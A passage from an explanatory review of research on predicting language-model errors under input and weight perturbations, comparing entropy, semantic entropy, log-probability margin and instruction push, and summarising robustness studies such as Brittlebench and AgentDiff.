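| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.668 | 0.657 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.727 | 0.722 |
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic) | 0.781 | 0.704 |

Falcon's entropy predicted failure no better than chance on web searches but moderately well on trivia. The type of entropy matters too. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning, so different wordings of one answer do not count as uncertainty. For Mistral, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.703 on TriviaQA but only 0.525 on GSM8K. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports AUCs of roughly 0.80 to 0.89 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA with other models. Ali and colleagues found that entropy profiles across a model's layers separated right from wrong multiple-choice answers better than a baseline did. Any test of ΔH needs a clean-entropy baseline from the same model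 and questions, because a value from another study could be far too high or too low.

### Margin and push

A perturbation causes an error only if it makes a wrong answer more probable than the correct one. The margin is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. In the clean swan example, it is ln(0.7/0.1), or 1.95 nats.

In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression and perturbation*, Wang and Bagci (2026) used margins to predict which abilities a model loses first when its weights are damaged. They tested eight instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used four kinds of random damage: adding noise to the weights, setting weights to zero, switching off neurons and removing layers. They also used three compression methods. Wanda and SparseGPT remove weights, and GPTQ stores them with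 fewer bits. Each model attempted 16 short-answer tasks, such as naming capitals or adding numbers, with 300 questions per task. It answered each question in four formats: choosing from a list, writing only the answer, writing it inside a JSON template, and writing it twice.

Wang and Bagci rescaled scores so that guessing gave 0 and the undamaged model scored 1. They then fitted the score c that remained after damage with

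c = exp(−n h)

where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of a task in a given format. At h = 0.5, a task with n = 1 keeps 61% of its score and a task with n = 2 keeps 37%.

Each task has one margin, averaged over its questions, so margin can't explain why the same task is more fragile in one format than in another. To explain this, Wang and Bagci introduced instruction push, which measures how much the format instruction raises the log-probability of the correctly formatted answer, compared with a prompt that contains only the question. For example, if the output {"answer": "Paris"} has a log-probability of −2 nats with a request for JSON and −15 nats without it, the push is 13 nats.

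They standardised margin and push within each model and used the sum as a predictor. This predictor came from a pilot on two models, so they tested it on the other six, using the three formats in which the model writes its answer. The table gives the correlation between each predictor and the logarithm of observed fragility.

| Model | Margin and push | Margin alone | Push alone |
|---|---|---|---|
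| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Median | 0.671 | 0.504 | 0.467 |

The combination did better than either part in every model. Its correlation of 0.671 corresponds to about 45% of the variation in fragility, compared with 25% for margin alone. Wang and Bagci call the result partial, and the predicted order of the three formats was exactly right in only four of the six models. They also tried three other ways to explain the formats' fragility from the undamaged model's confidence, but all three failed tests set in advance. It is still unclear why writing an answer twice is the most fragile format.

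Margin was a stronger predictor of differences between tasks once the effect of format was removed. It explained a median of 63% of that variance, and it did better than the undamaged model's accuracy in six of seven models. Wang and Bagci offer a simple argument for why margin should matter. Suppose damage adds a random amount σξ to a margin m, where σ grows with the strength of the damage. The answer stays right while m + σξ > 0, so its chance of survival depends only on the ratio m/σ. The fitted equation also requires −log c to be a task term, n, multiplied by a damage term, h. A function of m/σ can split into such a product only if it is a power, which gives

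n ∝ m^(−β) and h ∝ σ^β

The median estimate of β was 1.95. At β = 2, halving the margin makes a task four times as fragile. This analysis was exploratory and used data that Wang and Bagci had already seen. The argument would also apply to typos or activation noise if these shifted every margin by random amounts of similar size, but Wang and Bagci damaged only weights in their experiments.

### Margin as a rival to entropy

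Two predictions can have the same entropy but very different margins. If a model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, its entropy is 0.693 nats and a tiny perturbation can change its answer. If it gives one token a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over 40 others, its entropy is 0.694 nats, but the top token is 360 times as probable as any other. If that token is correct, the margin is 5.89 nats. Margin therefore seems to be a better predictor than entropy of whether a perturbation will change an answer.

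The main disadvantage of the true margin is that computing it requires the correct answer. The gap between the two most probable tokens can be computed without the answer but, like entropy, it doesn't distinguish a confident correct prediction from a confident wrong one. When the 0.7 probability moves from "cygnet" to "duck", the true margin falls from 1.95 to −1.95 nats, while the gap between the top two tokens stays at 1.95.

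Wang and Bagci tested three signals that need no correct answers. They fitted each signal on seven models and used it to predict how much ability the eighth had lost. The rise in badly formatted answers had an R² of 0.38, KL divergence from the undamaged model had −0.15, and the rise in NLL on a fixed text had −0.88. A negative R² means that predicting the average loss of ability every time would have been more accurate. They did not test entropy, but NLL and KL divergence are closely related to ΔH, so a ΔH threshold set on one model may not work for another.

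In another exploratory analysis, confidence fell more slowly than accuracy as the damage increased. Damaged models therefore became overconfident, and many of their errors were fluent answers in the right format. These findings may not extend to perturbed inputs, which leave the weights intact. Even for weight damage, the order in which tasks failed was less consistent for long answers, and under GPTQ that order differed between models.

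### What task-level tests add

Researchers can also perturb a benchmark and count how often answers change. This works for commercial models that do not reveal their full output distributions. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six Llama and Qwen models on questions with typos, added punctuation, extra context or new wording. In 99.8% of the cases checked, the edited question still contained everything needed to answer it.

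They split the variance in correctness into a part due to the questions and a part due to the wording:

Var(Y) = Var(average score of each question) + average(variance within each question)

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose two models each answer two questions in four wordings. One model always gets the same question right and the other question wrong. The other model gets each question right in two of the four wordings. Both score 50%, but wording accounts for none of the variance in the model with stable answers and all of it in the model with changing answers. Romanou and colleagues call this share brittleness. It was about half for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each prompt once, so some of this variation may come from random sampling.

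Llama 3.1 8B had the largest average loss, 21.6 percentage points, when extra characters such as quotation marks or line breaks surrounded the prompt. Every model lost between 6 and 10 points to typos and other word-level edits in the worst case of each benchmark. A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step made it more accurate, but only reduced its average loss under word-level edits from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

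*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested how changes in vocabulary and sentence structure affect 23 models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 points, while changing sentence structure lowered it by 1.64. Larger models were not consistently more robust. With synonyms, Qwen3 235B lost 9.4 points, Qwen3 4B lost 9.7 and Llama 3.2 1B lost 0.9.

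Raw accuracy losses are misleading here because the small Llama model scored 25.7% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it had little accuracy above chance to lose. Qwen3 235B lost 16% of its accuracy above chance, and Qwen3 4B lost 24%. Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters lost between 18% and 20%. Larger size therefore seems to improve stability in some families but does not guarantee it.

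Some of the synonyms also removed clues to the answer. In one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, "hierarchy of needs" became "ladder of necessities". A student who knew the theory by name could reasonably hesitate, so higher entropy would be appropriate. Part of the measured loss may therefore be due to worse questions.

This problem also affects a study of agents, here meaning models that solve a problem over several steps of reasoning or tool use. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics and on questions that require combining several documents. It compared paraphrases and synonyms, which alter the words that carry meaning, with changes of presentation such as reordering, formatting and irrelevant sentences. All the edits were meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. With edits matched by size, changing meaning-bearing words altered the final answer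 19.69 percentage points more often. The study compared each answer with the agent's own original answer, so correcting a mistake also counted as a change.

The average gap depends heavily on the Qwen models. Without them, it falls to 11.10 points, which implies a gap of about 40 points for Qwen. On a new model, Qwen2.5 14B, the gap was only 1.08 points in the conditions where Zhang and Guo expected it to appear. A small Qwen model wrote the paraphrases and synonyms, and another Qwen model checked that they kept the same answer, so some of them may have changed the problem. When a different model rejudged some of the answers, the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 conditions. According to the abstract of an earlier version, *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?*, statistical significance disappeared under stricter assumptions.

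The reasoning traces show a delayed effect, as Guda's activation rotations did. In Qwen2.5 14B, changing meaning-bearing words usually left the first action the same, but from the second step onwards the reasoning drifted further from the original than it did after changes in presentation.

### The case for entropy

Output entropy takes little extra compute, because a model already computes the necessary probabilities in a normal run. Semantic entropy and self-consistency require several sampled answers, and ΔH requires a second run and a clean version of the prompt. A deployed system could perturb each incoming prompt and check whether the prediction changes, which would take a few extra runs.

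Researchers can also measure entropy without knowing the correct answers, so they can use it on unlabeled private documents or open-ended writing. They still need labeled examples to choose how large a rise in entropy should trigger a warning, and to measure how many errors occur below that threshold. A threshold chosen using inputs with typos may be wrong for inputs with missing context, where a calibrated model's entropy should rise.

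Entropy can be computed at every token, so unlike a single accuracy score, it can show where in an answer a model became uncertain. But much of that uncertainty is harmless. A model that splits its probability equally between "begins" and "starts" has 0.69 nats of entropy at that word, and either word is fine.
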